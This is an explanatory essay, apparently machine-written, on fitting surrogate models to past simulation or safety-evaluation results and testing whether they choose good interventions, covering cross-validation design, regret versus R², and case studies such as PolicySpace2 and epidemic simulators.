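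A team can often use fewer repeats because the surrogate already does some averaging. If a leaf of a regression tree holds ten configurations with two repeats each, it averages over twenty runs, as if one configuration had been repeated twenty times. Habtemariam and Lee (2026), in *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models*, list this smoothing as a benefit of using a surrogate during a search. But the ten configurations have different true values, so the leaf's average smooths out real differences along with the noise.

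Some repeats are still necessary to measure the noise. Averages also hide the spread between seeds. Two training recipes might both average 0.90, with one ranging from 0.88 to 0.92 and the other from 0.70 to 1.00. A team that can train the final model only once would prefer the steadier recipe. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that fitting to averages does not fully account for randomness, and they mention surrogates that also predict the variance or quantiles.

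In *Agent-Based Model Calibration using Machine Learning Surrogates*, Lamperti, Roventini and Sani (2017) avoided repeated runs in their main experiments by using the same seed for every configuration. This removes the visible noise, but the surrogate then learns the outcomes under that one seed, which may differ from the average across seeds.

### A numeric target or a yes/no target

The outcome can be a number, such as the share of attacks that failed, or a yes/no label, such as whether the intervention met a safety standard. Lamperti and colleagues compared the two on a simulated stock market in which traders switch between strategies. They looked for configurations that produced daily returns like those of the S&P 500, and counted a configuration as good if a statistical test comparing the simulated and real returns gave a p-value above 5%. Fewer than 1% of configurations were good.

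The surrogate was a set of gradient-boosted trees, which resembles a random forest except that each new tree concentrates on the errors of earlier trees. After 2,500 runs, a surrogate fitted to yes/no labels found about 75% of the good configurations in a large held-out set. A surrogate fitted to the p-values found almost 95%, and about 70% after only 500 runs.

The p-values carry more information than yes/no labels. Configurations with p-values of 0.04 and 0.0001 are both labelled "no", but the first is nearly good enough, and a surrogate can use that difference to locate the boundary. This matters most when good configurations are rare, since 500 random runs would contain fewer than five of them.

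In a second simulation, of economic growth, the numeric surrogate found 90% and the yes/no surrogate 80%. This comparison is less direct because the yes/no label required both fast growth and a certain pattern of fluctuations, while the numeric target measured only the fluctuations.

A safety team should therefore fit its surrogate to the measured rates and apply any pass mark to the predictions afterwards.

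Some simulators produce a curve instead of a single number. Robertson and colleagues summarised each pair of hospitalisation and death curves with four numbers, which kept over 95% of the variation, and trained their random forest to predict those numbers. *Evaluating the impacts of interventions on different features of an epidemic curve* (2026) also uses random forests as surrogates for epidemic simulations. A safety team could similarly summarise the curve of attack success over successive turns of a conversation, since an average would not show that a defence fails only in later turns.

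### Which type of model to fit

The full comparison by Angione and colleagues covers four different run counts. Each figure here is the mean squared error on a randomly chosen fifth of the runs, so lower is better.

| Model | 200 runs | 400 runs | 800 runs | 1,600 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Non-linear support vector machine | 5.25 | 2.59 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
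| Gradient-boosted trees | 3.78 | 2.53 | 0.45 | 2.77 |
| Gaussian process | 4.28 | 1.93 | 0.33 | 37.02 |
| Linear regression | 5.24 | 4.37 | 13.44 | 24.18 |
| Linear support vector machine | 6.25 | 7.02 | 7.83 | 3.22 |
| Nearest neighbours | 12.90 | 13.42 | 1.36 | 7.40 |
| Random forest | 16.94 | 12.06 | 2.97 | 2.66 |
| Single decision tree | 19.73 | 14.32 | 3.86 | 2.25 |

A support vector machine used for regression ignores small errors when fitting a function, and its non-linear version can fit curves. The nearest-neighbours method uses the average outcome of the most similar past runs as its prediction.

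The neural network had the lowest error every time, partly because the researchers tried several network depths for each batch of runs. It was the slowest to train, but training on 1,600 runs took less than twelve minutes, which is negligible compared with the time a safety evaluation takes.

In the last column, with 1,600 runs, Angione and colleagues report that the single decision tree predicted the same value for every configuration. Six of the other eight models had higher errors than the tree, so they apparently did worse than a constant prediction. The random forest's error at this size is 4.31 in the paper's text and 2.66 in its table, but both figures are worse than the tree's. Only the neural network and the non-linear support vector machine had clearly learned something.

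The Gaussian process's error rose from 0.33 with 800 runs to 37.02 with 1,600. Angione and colleagues attribute this to the method's assumption of smoothness. However, the same method worked well with 800 runs of the same simulator, so the fitting procedure may have failed instead. Each batch had its own design, and the researchers report one result for each model and batch, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to chance.

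Other comparisons favour other models. Angione and colleagues could not get a usable surrogate from XGBoost, the boosted-tree software that Lamperti and colleagues used successfully. A thesis from Boğaziçi University, *Analysis of agent-based simulation models through metamodeling*, compares support vector regression with random forests on simulations of segregation and traffic. It concludes that support vector regression is promising only for predicting outputs, and that random forests are preferable for showing how inputs affect the outcome because they lose little accuracy.

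No type of model is the most accurate on every dataset, so a team should fit several to its own data and compare them with a baseline that always predicts the average of the past results. With 150 past tests, this takes minutes. If a model doesn't predict better than the baseline, the team shouldn't use it to choose which interventions to test.

### Adding runs in rounds

With *sequential sampling*, a team can choose its runs in stages. It fits a surrogate to a first batch, uses the surrogate to choose the next runs, and then refits it with the new results.

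One rule is to run the configurations where the surrogate is least certain. In a forest, disagreement between the trees is a convenient measure of uncertainty. If three trees predict 0.84, 0.79 and 0.86 for one configuration and 0.45, 0.88 and 0.71 for another, the team should run the second, because a new result there will probably change the surrogate more.

*Exploring the behavior space of agent-based simulation models using random forest metamodels* (Edali and Yücel, 2019) combined this rule with random forests, starting from a Latin hypercube. According to Habtemariam and Lee's summary, these forests were significantly more accurate than those fitted to random designs, and the added runs revealed tipping points that random sampling missed. This makes sense, since trees disagree most where a small change in an input has a large effect. The Boğaziçi thesis also finds that sequential sampling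 gives more accurate forests. Edali and Yücel later applied a forest with this kind of sampling to influenza in *Analysis of an individual‐based influenza epidemic model using random forest metamodels* (2020). *Mapping Complex Agent-Based Model Parameter Spaces Using Metamodels and Mixed Adaptive Sampling* extends the approach to simulators with many inputs.

Running the configurations with the least certain predictions improves the surrogate across the whole space, including areas where every candidate is bad. A team that only wants the best candidates may prefer to use its runs near those candidates. Lamperti and colleagues did this by running a random selection of the configurations that their surrogate labelled good. If it labelled none of them good, they ran the ones with the least certain labels.

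They tested this rule on the growth simulation with an easier target, average growth above 0.5%, and 100 seeds for each configuration. The search began with 35 random configurations out of a million and continued until it had evaluated 500. For the surrogate, they tried boosted trees and logistic regression, a much simpler model that estimates the probability of a "yes" from a weighted sum of the inputs. Of the configurations the surrogate labelled good, 94.7% were also good in the simulator for boosted trees and 94.2% for logistic regression. Rescaling the boosted trees' probabilities raised the 94.7% to 99.3%.

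In the same results, each search evaluated 500 configurations, of which 416 were good in the search with logistic regression and 305 in the search with boosted trees. Logistic regression misclassified 61 of its 416 good configurations, while the trees misclassified none of theirs. This was a single comparison on an easy target, but it suggests that a better classifier, in this case the trees, can lead a search to fewer good configurations.

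Habtemariam and Lee found stronger evidence of this. They generated data from simulations with known settings, then tried to recover those settings from the data. In each round, a search method proposed 50 configurations, the surrogate ranked them, and the simulator ran the 25 it ranked highest. They updated the surrogate with the results before the next round. A full search took 1,275 simulator runs instead of 2,500.

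The surrogates' fit was measured with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average outcome. On the stock-market simulation, a neural network with an R² of about 0.2 recovered the settings with an average error of 0.229. A linear surrogate with an R² of −2.94, far worse than predicting the average, had an error of 0.254 with the same search method and error measure. That difference of 0.025 is much smaller than the variation between repeated searches with the same method. The search used only the surrogate's ranking, so errors in the level of its predictions did no harm.

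Fit may still matter, because keeping the top half is a forgiving screen. Even a random ranking would pass the best configuration half the time. A safety team that tests 20 candidates out of 300 keeps only one in fifteen. Across all their experiments, Habtemariam and Lee found that no surrogate recovered the settings significantly better than searching without one, and that two simple surrogates did significantly worse with one of the search methods. The reliable benefit was speed. On the stock-market simulation, searches with a surrogate took 37% less time on average.

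### PolicySpace2: the simulator and the target

PolicySpace2 simulates households, firms, local governments and a bank in Brazilian metropolitan regions, normally from 2010 to 2020. Local governments can spend part of their budget on poor households by buying homes for them, giving them rent vouchers or giving them cash, or they can have no policy. The simulator's developer had designed and tested it mainly for Brasília, the capital. Furtado and Andreão wanted to compare these four options in all 46 regions.

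The dataset consisted of 11,076 existing simulation runs, many of them from 32 sets of sensitivity tests that typically tried seven values of a setting, with twenty runs per value. Brasília accounted for 48.67% of the runs, while most other regions had about 117 runs each. The inputs were the region, the policy and the simulator's other settings, such as tax rates, firms' markup on prices, and how many job candidates a firm considers.

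For the target, Furtado and Andreão labelled a run "optimal" if it was in the top quarter of all runs for GDP and the bottom quarter for the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. About 5.8% of runs qualified. The simulator outputs both quantities as numbers, so the researchers could have predicted each one and applied the cut-offs later. The results of Lamperti and colleagues suggest this would have worked better.

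The label also depends on which other runs are in the data. Brasília has the most unequal population of the 46 regions, and its runs fill so much of the upper part of the inequality ranking that a run from another region can reach the lowest quarter more easily than it could if every region had the same number of runs. A safety team would create the same problem by calling an intervention good if it ranked in the top quarter of past tests, because adding a batch of poor interventions would move some mediocre ones into that quarter.

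### The test results

Furtado and Andreão fitted a forest of 10,000 trees to three quarters of the runs, chosen at random, and tested it on the remaining 2,769:

| Simulator's result | Forest predicted not optimal | Forest predicted optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Not optimal | 2,602 | 2 |
| Optimal | 21 | 144 |

Three common measures follow from these counts:

accuracy = (2,602 + 144) / 2,769 = 0.992

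precision = 144 / (144 + 2) = 0.986

recall = 144 / (144 + 21) = 0.873

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right. Precision is the share of predicted optima that were real, and recall is the share of real optima that the forest found.

The accuracy is less impressive than it looks because only 165 of the 2,769 runs were optimal. Labeling every run "not optimal" would be right for the other 2,604, an accuracy of 0.940. The researchers also tried a neural network and a support vector machine, and both labeled every run this way. A vote that combined several models found only 31 of the 165 optimal runs.

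The region alone is also a strong predictor of whether a run is optimal. In the simulator, every run for São Paulo was optimal, as were 81% for Belo Horizonte and 55% for Rio de Janeiro, while 37 of the 46 regions had no optimal runs. A rule that answered "optimal" for those three cities and "not optimal" everywhere else would be right for about 96.7% of the 11,076 runs. It would find 64% of the optima, with a precision of 75%. The forest clearly improves on that, but much of its accuracy comes from identifying the city, which is little help in choosing a policy. The random split may also overstate the forest's accuracy, because repeats of the same configuration can fall in both the training and test sets.

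### A million new configurations

Furtado and Andreão then generated a million new configurations and had the forest classify them. They picked regions and policies uniformly at random. They drew each numeric setting from a normal distribution with the mean of the original runs and three times their standard deviation, cut off at fixed limits. The sensitivity tests had varied settings in separate batches, but the new draw varied all of them at once and over a wider range. Many of the new configurations must therefore be unlike anything the simulator had run.

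The share of optimal results changed a great deal:

| Policy | Simulator runs (%) | Forest's predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Buying homes | 2.59 | 3.62 |
| No policy | 3.91 | 17.87 |
| Rent vouchers | 10.37 | 31.03 |
| Cash aid | 13.93 | 32.92 |

The four policies rank in the same order in both columns, but the levels differ. With no policy, the share of optimal results is more than four times higher in the forest's predictions than in the simulator. Buying homes was 1.3 percentage points worse than no policy in the simulator and 14.3 points worse in the forest's predictions. Cash aid made an optimal result 3.6 times as likely as no policy in the simulator, but only 1.8 times as likely in the forest's predictions. Cash aid is the best choice in both columns, but someone weighing its benefit against its cost would get very different answers depending on which column they used.

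The agreement in order is weak evidence that the original results are robust, although Furtado and Andreão see it as a sign that they are. The forest learned from those same runs, so it should reproduce their main pattern. A million predictions don't make the result more precise either, because all the information about the simulator still comes from 11,076 runs. With about 250,000 predictions for each policy, the standard error of a share like 17.87% is less than 0.1 percentage points, but that covers only the error in estimating the forest's average prediction.

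### How much the mix of regions explains

Part of the rise in the overall share of optimal results comes from the different mix of regions. Only 1.06% of Brasília's simulator runs were optimal, and the city went from nearly half of the runs to about 2% of the new configurations. But if every region had equal weight and kept its simulator rate, the overall share would rise only from 5.8% to 7.7%, compared with the forest's 21.4%.

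The mix of policies changed too, with no policy in 63% of the simulator runs but in a quarter of the new configurations. Weighting the four policies equally also gives 7.7%. The published tables aren't detailed enough to make both corrections together. If the two effects multiplied, the share would be about 10%, still less than half the forest's figure.

Comparing each region with itself removes the regional mix altogether:

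| Region | Simulator runs optimal (%) | Forest's predictions optimal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | 100.00 | 31.10 |
| Belo Horizonte | 81.08 | 77.06 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 54.73 | 27.95 |
| Curitiba | 47.86 | 46.99 |
| Campinas | 32.88 | 41.01 |
| Brasília | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| Porto Alegre | 0.00 | 10.52 |
| Joinville | 0.00 | 19.99 |

In the 37 regions with no optimal simulator runs, the forest predicted that between 10.5% and 20.0% of configurations would be optimal. In São Paulo, all of the simulator runs were optimal, but the forest predicted that less than a third of configurations would be.

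Two explanations are plausible. The new settings may really produce optimal results in places where the old ones never did, because they cover a much wider range. Or the forest may be applying patterns from a few large cities to regions where they don't hold. The forest's predictions with no policy give some support to the second. They fall between about 12% and 19% for 39 of the 46 regions, although these regions range from Recife, with 3.7 million people, to Ilhéus-Itabuna, with fewer than 400,000. That would happen if most trees never separated these regions and relied on the other settings instead.

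Some of those other settings describe the simulation rather than the economy, including the share of the population it includes and the number of days it runs. Both tended to be higher in the forest's optimal cases than in the simulator's. Furtado and Andreão interpret this as an advantage of larger cities and of longer periods for benefits to build up. A simpler possibility is that a bigger or longer simulation produces more GDP and so passes the cut-off more easily. A safety team could make the same mistake by including the number of test prompts or the length of the attack as an input and letting the surrogate search for its "best" value. These should be the same for all candidates.

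The recommendations for individual regions have the least support. Furtado and Andreão report that rent vouchers are the best option in 24 regions and cash aid in 19. Only nine regions had any optimal runs in the simulator, so at least 34 of the 43 recommendations are for places where no policy had produced the result the forest was predicting.

### Going back to the simulator

More runs of PolicySpace2 could settle much of this, but the published procedure doesn't include running the predicted optima back through the simulator. In the last two of its eight steps, the researchers apply the forest to the new configurations and analyse the results.

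Lamperti and colleagues point out that even a precise surrogate is an approximation, and recommend using the original model to study the good configurations and their close neighbours. Robertson and colleagues did something similar with CityCOVID. They used their forest to find settings that matched Chicago's hospitalisations and deaths, then ran 100 of those settings in the simulator with 50 seeds each. The forest predicted that the settings would give too many cases about as often as too few. In the simulator, they generally gave too many hospitalisations and too few deaths. Part of that error came from CityCOVID itself, since settings found without the forest had the same problem, but it had not shown up in the forest's predictions.

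The same check would have been practical for PolicySpace2. A batch of twenty runs takes thirty minutes, so running fifty of the predicted optima with twenty seeds each would take 25 hours, compared with nearly 300 for the original runs. Campinas would be a good place to start, because the forest predicts that 0.9% of configurations there are optimal with no policy and 98.5% with cash aid. Twenty simulator runs with no policy and twenty with cash aid, using settings drawn from the new configurations, would take an hour and show whether the difference is anywhere near that large.

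## Testing the surrogate on held-out runs

The usual way to test a surrogate is to leave some past results out of the fitting and compare its predictions with them. This requires no new evaluations, but what the test shows depends on which results the team leaves out. A surrogate that accurately predicts a fourth run of a configuration used in the fitting may still predict a new configuration poorly. Even if its predictions for new configurations are good on average, it can rank the wrong candidate first.

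### Four ways to hold out data

| What the team holds out | Question the test answers |
|---|---|
| Random runs | Can the surrogate predict another run, often of a configuration it has already seen? |
| Whole configurations | Can it predict a new mix of familiar components? |
| Whole interventions | Can it predict a type of intervention that is missing from its data? |
| The best-performing region | Can it recognise candidates that are better than any it was fitted to? |

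The tests usually get harder from top to bottom. If every configuration has only one run, the first two are the same.

If a team's 300 candidates are new mixes of components it has already tested, the team should at least hold out whole configurations. This means putting all runs of a configuration in the same group, along with near-copies such as a pilot and the full training run that followed it.

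If some of the 300 candidates contain a new type of intervention, the team should also hold out whole interventions. For example, it could remove every test that used adversarial training, fit the surrogate to the rest, and predict the removed tests. A forest with only an on/off input for adversarial training cannot predict its effect, because that input is "off" in every training row. No tree can split on it, so the forest scores each candidate as if it had no adversarial training. The surrogate could predict a new method's effect only if other inputs describe what the method has in common with the old ones, such as the number of harmful examples or the number of layers it changes.

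The team also hopes to find a candidate safer than anything it has tested, so it should try holding out its best results. It could set aside the 30 best of its 150 tests and 30 others chosen at random, then fit the surrogate to the remaining 90. The surrogate would rank the 60 held-out tests, and the team would count how many of the best 30 land in the top half. A random ranking would put about 15 there. The order within the best 30 matters too, since the team will be choosing among candidates like these.

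A team that compares several surrogates needs to test the chosen one on results that weren't used to fit or choose it. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, did this with surrogates for groups of language-model agents that exchange opinions on a question. Itkin used 30 questions for fitting, 12 for choosing the surrogate's settings and 18 for the final test, and kept all the runs on one question in the same group. A harder test used both new questions and a new network connecting the agents. If a surrogate does worse when both change, nobody can tell from that test which change was responsible, so it is better to also test each change separately.

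### Repeats on both sides of a random split

Suppose the team's 150 tests cover 50 configurations with three seeds each, and the team holds out 38 tests at random. About 94% of the held-out tests will share a configuration with at least one test in the fitting data.

This can make a useless surrogate look good. Take a lookup table that stores the average result of each configuration it has seen and predicts the overall average for any other. Let the true values of the configurations have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the runs of one configuration a standard deviation of 0.03. When the other two runs of a configuration are in the table, the expected squared error on the third is 0.03² × 1.5 = 0.00135. The total variance is 0.10² + 0.03² = 0.0109, so

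R² = 1 − 0.00135 / 0.0109 = 0.88

The table's R² is about zero on a new configuration. A forest with small leaves behaves partly like this table, because repeats of a configuration have identical inputs and always fall in the same leaf.

The random split of the PolicySpace2 runs would have put about fifteen of a typical setting's twenty repeats in the training set and five in the test set. This is an inference from the design Furtado and Andreão describe. Splitting by whole settings instead would show how much the repeats contributed to the forest's high accuracy.

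### Predicting what an intervention does

A surrogate can also learn the wrong effect for an intervention from past results, even if it predicts every held-out result correctly. Suppose a filter raises the safety of weak models from 0.60 to 0.70 and of strong models from 0.85 to 0.90. In the past, the team added the filter only to weak models. Its records contain filtered models at 0.70 and unfiltered ones at 0.85, so a surrogate that doesn't know which models were weak will learn that the filter lowers safety by 0.15. It will still predict held-out results from the same records correctly. Adding the model's strength as an input would not fix this, because the records contain no weak model without the filter and no strong model with it. The team would have to run some tests with the filter assigned at random.

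Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (2024), give a definition of what the surrogate should get right. It uses two translations. The first, τ, turns the simulator's detailed output into the totals that the surrogate predicts, such as the number of infected people. The second, ω, turns each intervention in the simulator into a matching intervention in the surrogate. The surrogate is interventionally consistent if two routes give the same distribution of outcomes for every intervention ι of interest:

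- apply ι in the simulator, then convert the output with τ
- convert ι with ω, then apply the result in the surrogate

An exact match is rarely possible, so Dyer and colleagues measure the *abstraction error*, which is the average difference between the two distributions:

abstraction error = E[ d( τ(simulator under ι), surrogate under ω(ι) ) ]

Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The average is over interventions drawn from a distribution the user chooses, so a policymaker can give more weight to the likely options. But the average can be low even if the surrogate is badly wrong about one intervention.

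To train a surrogate, they draw interventions from that distribution, run the simulator under each one, and store each intervention with its converted output. They then adjust the surrogate and ω together to maximize the probability the surrogate assigns to the stored outputs. The main practical difference from ordinary fitting is that the training data include the interventions.

They tried this on a simulated epidemic in which each cell of a square grid is one person, who is susceptible, infected or recovered. At each step, a susceptible person with k infected neighbours catches the disease with probability

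1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

Infected people recover with a fixed probability, and recovered people become susceptible again with another fixed probability. A lockdown sets α to zero for about five steps, starting between steps 5 and 10.

Dyer and colleagues built three kinds of surrogate: the standard differential equations for this type of epidemic, a recurrent neural network (a network that processes a sequence one step at a time), and a combination of the two. They trained each kind once on runs without lockdowns and once on a mixture of runs with and without them. These are the median squared errors over five training repeats, in the paper's units:

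| Surrogate | Training runs | Error on mixed test runs | Error on test runs without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | No lockdowns | 49.4 | 2.95 |
| Network | Mixed | 3.48 | 4.13 |
| Equations and network | No lockdowns | 18.5 | 2.52 |
| Equations and network | Mixed | 3.35 | 3.59 |
| Equations | No lockdowns | 22.4 | 4.36 |
| Equations | Mixed | 8.15 | 18.4 |

Testing these surrogates only on runs without lockdowns would always favor the version trained without lockdowns. On the mixed runs, that version's error is 2.7 to 14 times as large as the other version's. In its training data, α never changed during a run, so it had no examples of transmission suddenly stopping.

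The errors also affected the ranking of policies. In the simulator, any lockdown led to fewer infections than no lockdown. In all five training repeats, the network trained without lockdowns failed to rank "no lockdown" last, and in one it ranked it first. None of the surrogates trained on mixed runs ranked it first, although the equations alone failed to rank it last in two of five repeats.

When the interventions were included, error on runs without lockdowns rose about 40% for the two surrogates with a network and more than fourfold for the equations alone. The equations have only ω to adjust, so fitting it meant compromising between the two kinds of run.

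The mixed test runs had new lockdown dates and infection rates, but lockdowns were still the only policy. The experiment therefore shows that a surrogate can learn to predict an intervention's effects from examples of that intervention. It gives no evidence that a surrogate trained on lockdowns could predict the effect of vaccination. A safety team that holds out whole interventions is testing this harder kind of prediction, where the surrogate has seen no examples of the intervention.

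### When a surrogate's output becomes its next input

A surrogate that scores a whole intervention makes only one prediction. Other surrogates replace the agents inside a simulation, where each prediction changes what the agents face at the next step. A safety team could use this second kind to replace the simulated attacker in a long conversation, or the agents in a test of how AI systems behave in groups.

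In an earlier paper, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026), a standard bound shows how errors can build up. Let ε be the largest error the surrogate makes in one step along the real population's path, and let L be the most by which the surrogate's rule can multiply a gap between two states in one step. After T steps, the error is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.01, the limit on the error after 20 steps is 0.02 if L is 0.5, 0.20 if L is 1, and 1.87 if L is 1.2. The actual error may be much smaller, but the same one-step accuracy can be sufficient in one simulation and useless in another. The one-step error also has to be measured on states that the population visits, since the error on other inputs may be different.

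In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle. At each step, a language model read a description of where the other agents were and chose whether its agent should advance, stay or move back. A run of 100 steps took 1,700 calls to the model. They wanted to replace these calls with a surrogate that predicts the probabilities of the three actions from numerical features of the other agents' positions.

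The language model could get the positions in three formats: six summary numbers, a histogram labelled by the centre of each bin, or the same histogram labelled by the edges of each bin. Each format had its own surrogate, which had to pass four levels of testing:

1. *Stability.* Does the surrogate predict a second batch of responses to the same inputs?
2. *New inputs.* Does it predict responses to artificial arrangements of agents that were left out of the fitting?
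3. *Support.* Do the training data cover the arrangements that a running population produces, and did the language model respond consistently to similar arrangements?
4. *New runs.* Does the surrogate, running on its own output, match new runs with the language model?

The first level deliberately puts repeats of the same input on both sides of the split. This is a sensible way to check whether responses are reproducible, but Ezaki and colleagues say it doesn't test new inputs. However, they did use it to choose the type of model.

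All three surrogates passed the second level, but both histogram surrogates failed the third. For the version with bin centres, none of the 36 arrangements in the check had adequate support. For the version with bin edges, every arrangement's histogram had an exact match in the training data, but the model's responses to the most similar arrangements often disagreed. Only 5.3% of the 1,430 arrangements with 16 other agents had adequate support. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was noise, a missing input or a change in the language model over time. They stopped work on both surrogates without testing them in a full run.

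On 30 arrangements from running populations, the surrogate for the summary numbers gave "stay" an average probability of 0.13, but the language model never stayed. The surrogate had learned to stay from artificial arrangements in which two equal groups faced each other, and it applied this too widely. Even a small bias like this matters because an agent that wrongly stays changes the arrangement all the others face at the next step.

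The researchers built a second version of the surrogate that treated balanced arrangements separately, and tested both versions against 44 new runs. The average error in the share of agents that moved fell by 0.057. Correcting the individual actions improved the group prediction only a little, lowering the error in the population's final alignment by 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some results got worse.

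The later study by Itkin supports the same conclusion. In 9,455 recorded runs with 32 agents each, giving the surrogate the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved its predictions of that agent's next opinion in all 16 settings, but improved its predictions of the whole group's opinion in only some. If the team cares about a group outcome, it has to test the surrogate on that outcome.

### A good fit and the worst choice

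For a surrogate that scores whole interventions, the more common problem is that it can fit well on average and still lead to a poor choice. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove this with two small constructions in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*

In the first, half of the candidates have a true value of 1 and the other half have a true value of 0. The surrogate scores every candidate perfectly, except for one worthless candidate that it scores at 1.1. That candidate has the highest score, so the surrogate selects it, and the regret is 1, the largest possible. With 300 candidates, the squared errors add up to 1.1² = 1.21. The squared differences between the true values and their average of 0.5 add up to 300 × 0.25 = 75. So

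R² = 1 − 1.21 / 75 = 0.984

With 10,000 candidates the R² would be 0.9995, and the choice would be just as bad.

The construction also works without the score of 1.1, which exceeds the maximum possible share of failed attacks. If the good candidates have a true value of 0.9 and the surrogate gives one worthless candidate a score of 0.95, the R² is 0.985 and the surrogate still picks the worthless one.

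A surrogate can also have a terrible R² and still pick the best candidate. Suppose two candidates have true values of 0 and 1, and the surrogate scores them at 0 and 3. Its R² is −7, but it selects the better one. In Habtemariam and Lee's searches, a surrogate with an R² of −2.94 did almost as well as a much more accurate one.

The second construction compares two surrogates with the same average squared error. One of 300 candidates has a true value of 1 and the others have a true value of 0.

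| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Off by 0.1 on every candidate | Right on 299 candidates, off by 1.73 on one worthless candidate |
| Mean squared error | 0.1² = 0.01 | 1.73² / 300 = 0.01 |
| Score of the best candidate | At least 0.9 | 1 |
| Highest score of any other candidate | At most 0.1 | 1.73 |
| Regret | 0 | 1 |

Surrogate A is wrong everywhere, but its errors are too small to change which candidate comes first, while Surrogate B makes a single error that changes which candidate is selected. Mean squared error can't distinguish the two because it doesn't record where the errors are.

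These constructions prove that such failures are possible. They say nothing about how often real surrogates fail like this.

### The order of clearly separated candidates

Ma and Zhao also show that a surrogate's selection is within ε of the best candidate in every possible pool if and only if the surrogate scores one candidate above another whenever the first candidate's true value is more than ε higher. Here ε is the tolerance, the largest regret the team would accept.

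Here ε is 0.05. If the surrogate reverses a pair whose true values are 0.90 and 0.80, it selects the worse one from a pool containing only those two, and the regret is 0.10. Conversely, if it selects a candidate more than 0.05 below the best in some pool, it must have scored that candidate at least as high as the best one, so it reversed or tied a clearly separated pair.

A surrogate can meet the criterion and still make large errors. It can compress all its scores into a narrow range, and it can rank candidates within 0.05 of each other in the wrong order any number of times.

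In another way, the guarantee is much stricter than a team needs. A pool of 300 candidates has 44,850 pairs, and one clear reversal in any pair breaks the guarantee, even if both candidates are too unsafe to be selected from the full pool. This is because the guarantee covers every pool, including one with just those two candidates. Checking it would also require the true value of every candidate, and a team that knew those values wouldn't need a surrogate. A team can therefore only estimate how often reversals occur, or how often they affect the selection.

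### Three measures compared on 432 surrogates

To find out which measure is the best guide to regret, Ma and Zhao needed problems in which they knew the value of every candidate. They used three tasks from machine learning:

- 1,152 settings of a gradient-boosting model that predicts the progression of diabetes
- 576 settings of a support vector machine that classifies breast tumours
- 15,625 small neural networks for classifying images, from a public benchmark called NAS-Bench-201

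Each value came from real training, which makes 17,353 training outcomes in total. None of the tasks concerns safety.

They fitted surrogates of six types, including random forests, nearest neighbours and ridge regression (a linear model that keeps its coefficients small). They trained each type on sets of three sizes, from 40 to 160 candidates on the first two tasks and from 100 to 400 on the third, with four seeds for each size. This gave 72 surrogates for each task and kind of training data, or 432 across the three tasks and two kinds of data. The *representative* data were a random sample of the candidates. The *biased* data came only from the worse half, so training on them is like holding out the best-performing region.

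For each surrogate, they calculated the average regret when it selected from random pools of 100. They then checked how closely three measures tracked that regret:

- R² over the candidates
- the *reversal rate*, the chance that the surrogate reverses a random pair whose true values differ by more than the tolerance
- a *selection statistic*, the chance that one new random candidate beats the surrogate's selection from a separate pool by more than the tolerance

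The tolerance was 5% of the range of values on the first two tasks and two percentage points of accuracy on the third. These are the rank correlations with regret, where 1 means that the measure puts the 72 surrogates in exactly the right order:

| Task | Training data | R² | Reversal rate | Selection statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Representative | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Gradient boosting | Biased | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
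| Support vector machine | Representative | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Support vector machine | Biased | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Network architectures | Representative | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Network architectures | Biased | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

R² was a reasonable guide on the first two tasks, where its correlations were between 0.59 and 0.80. It was a poor guide on the architecture task, where its correlation was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.54) when the data were biased.

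The type of task affected R²'s correlation more than removing the top half of the data did, which never changed it by more than 0.05. Ma and Zhao describe the first two tasks as smooth, with few inputs. In the architecture task, each input is a choice between operations, and the effect of one choice can depend on the others. A safety intervention made of components that are on or off looks more like the architecture task, so R² will probably be a weak guide for a safety team. This is a guess by analogy, as nobody has made the same comparison for safety interventions.

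The reversal rate was better than R² in all six conditions but clearly worse than the selection statistic. The reversal rate gives a reversal between two poor candidates the same weight as one that changes the selection.

Ma and Zhao measured both the selection statistic and the regret by letting the surrogate select from pools of candidates, which gives the statistic an advantage and makes its correlations with regret less surprising. They acknowledge this and say the useful finding is that a team could measure the statistic in practice. When they estimated it from only 120 trials per surrogate, the correlations fell to between 0.80 and 0.94, but it was still the best of the three measures in every condition.

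The statistic isn't zero even for a perfect surrogate, because a new candidate sometimes really is better than everything in a pool of 100. It is therefore more useful for comparing surrogates on the same task than as an absolute measure of error.

All three measures did worse on the support vector machine than on gradient boosting. About a quarter of the support vector machine's settings were within the tolerance of the best one, compared with 8.4% for gradient boosting and 2.5% for the architectures. When so many candidates are nearly as good as the best, most surrogates have low regret, so there is little difference between them to detect.

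A safety team can run a rough version of this check on its 150 past tests. It splits them into five groups of 30, keeping all runs of a configuration in the same group, and predicts the results in each group with a surrogate fitted to the other four. It then draws many random pools of ten from each group and compares the measured value of the surrogate's top-ranked test in each pool with the best measured value in that pool. The average difference will somewhat overstate the regret, because the best measured value in a pool is partly luck. The check is also easier than the real task, which is to find the best of 300 candidates rather than the best of ten.

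## Why errors gather at the top of the ranking

The regret of a choice depends directly on the surrogate's errors at only two candidates: the one it selects, x̂, and the one that is truly best, which this section calls x*. Adding and subtracting their scores splits the regret into three parts:

v(x*) − v(x̂) = [v(x*) − s(x*)] + [s(x*) − s(x̂)] + [s(x̂) − v(x̂)]

The first part is the *under-prediction* at the best candidate, the amount by which its true value exceeds its score. The middle part can't be positive, because x̂ has the highest score. The last part is the over-prediction at the selected candidate. So, as Ma and Zhao restate a known result,

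regret ≤ under-prediction at x* + over-prediction at x̂

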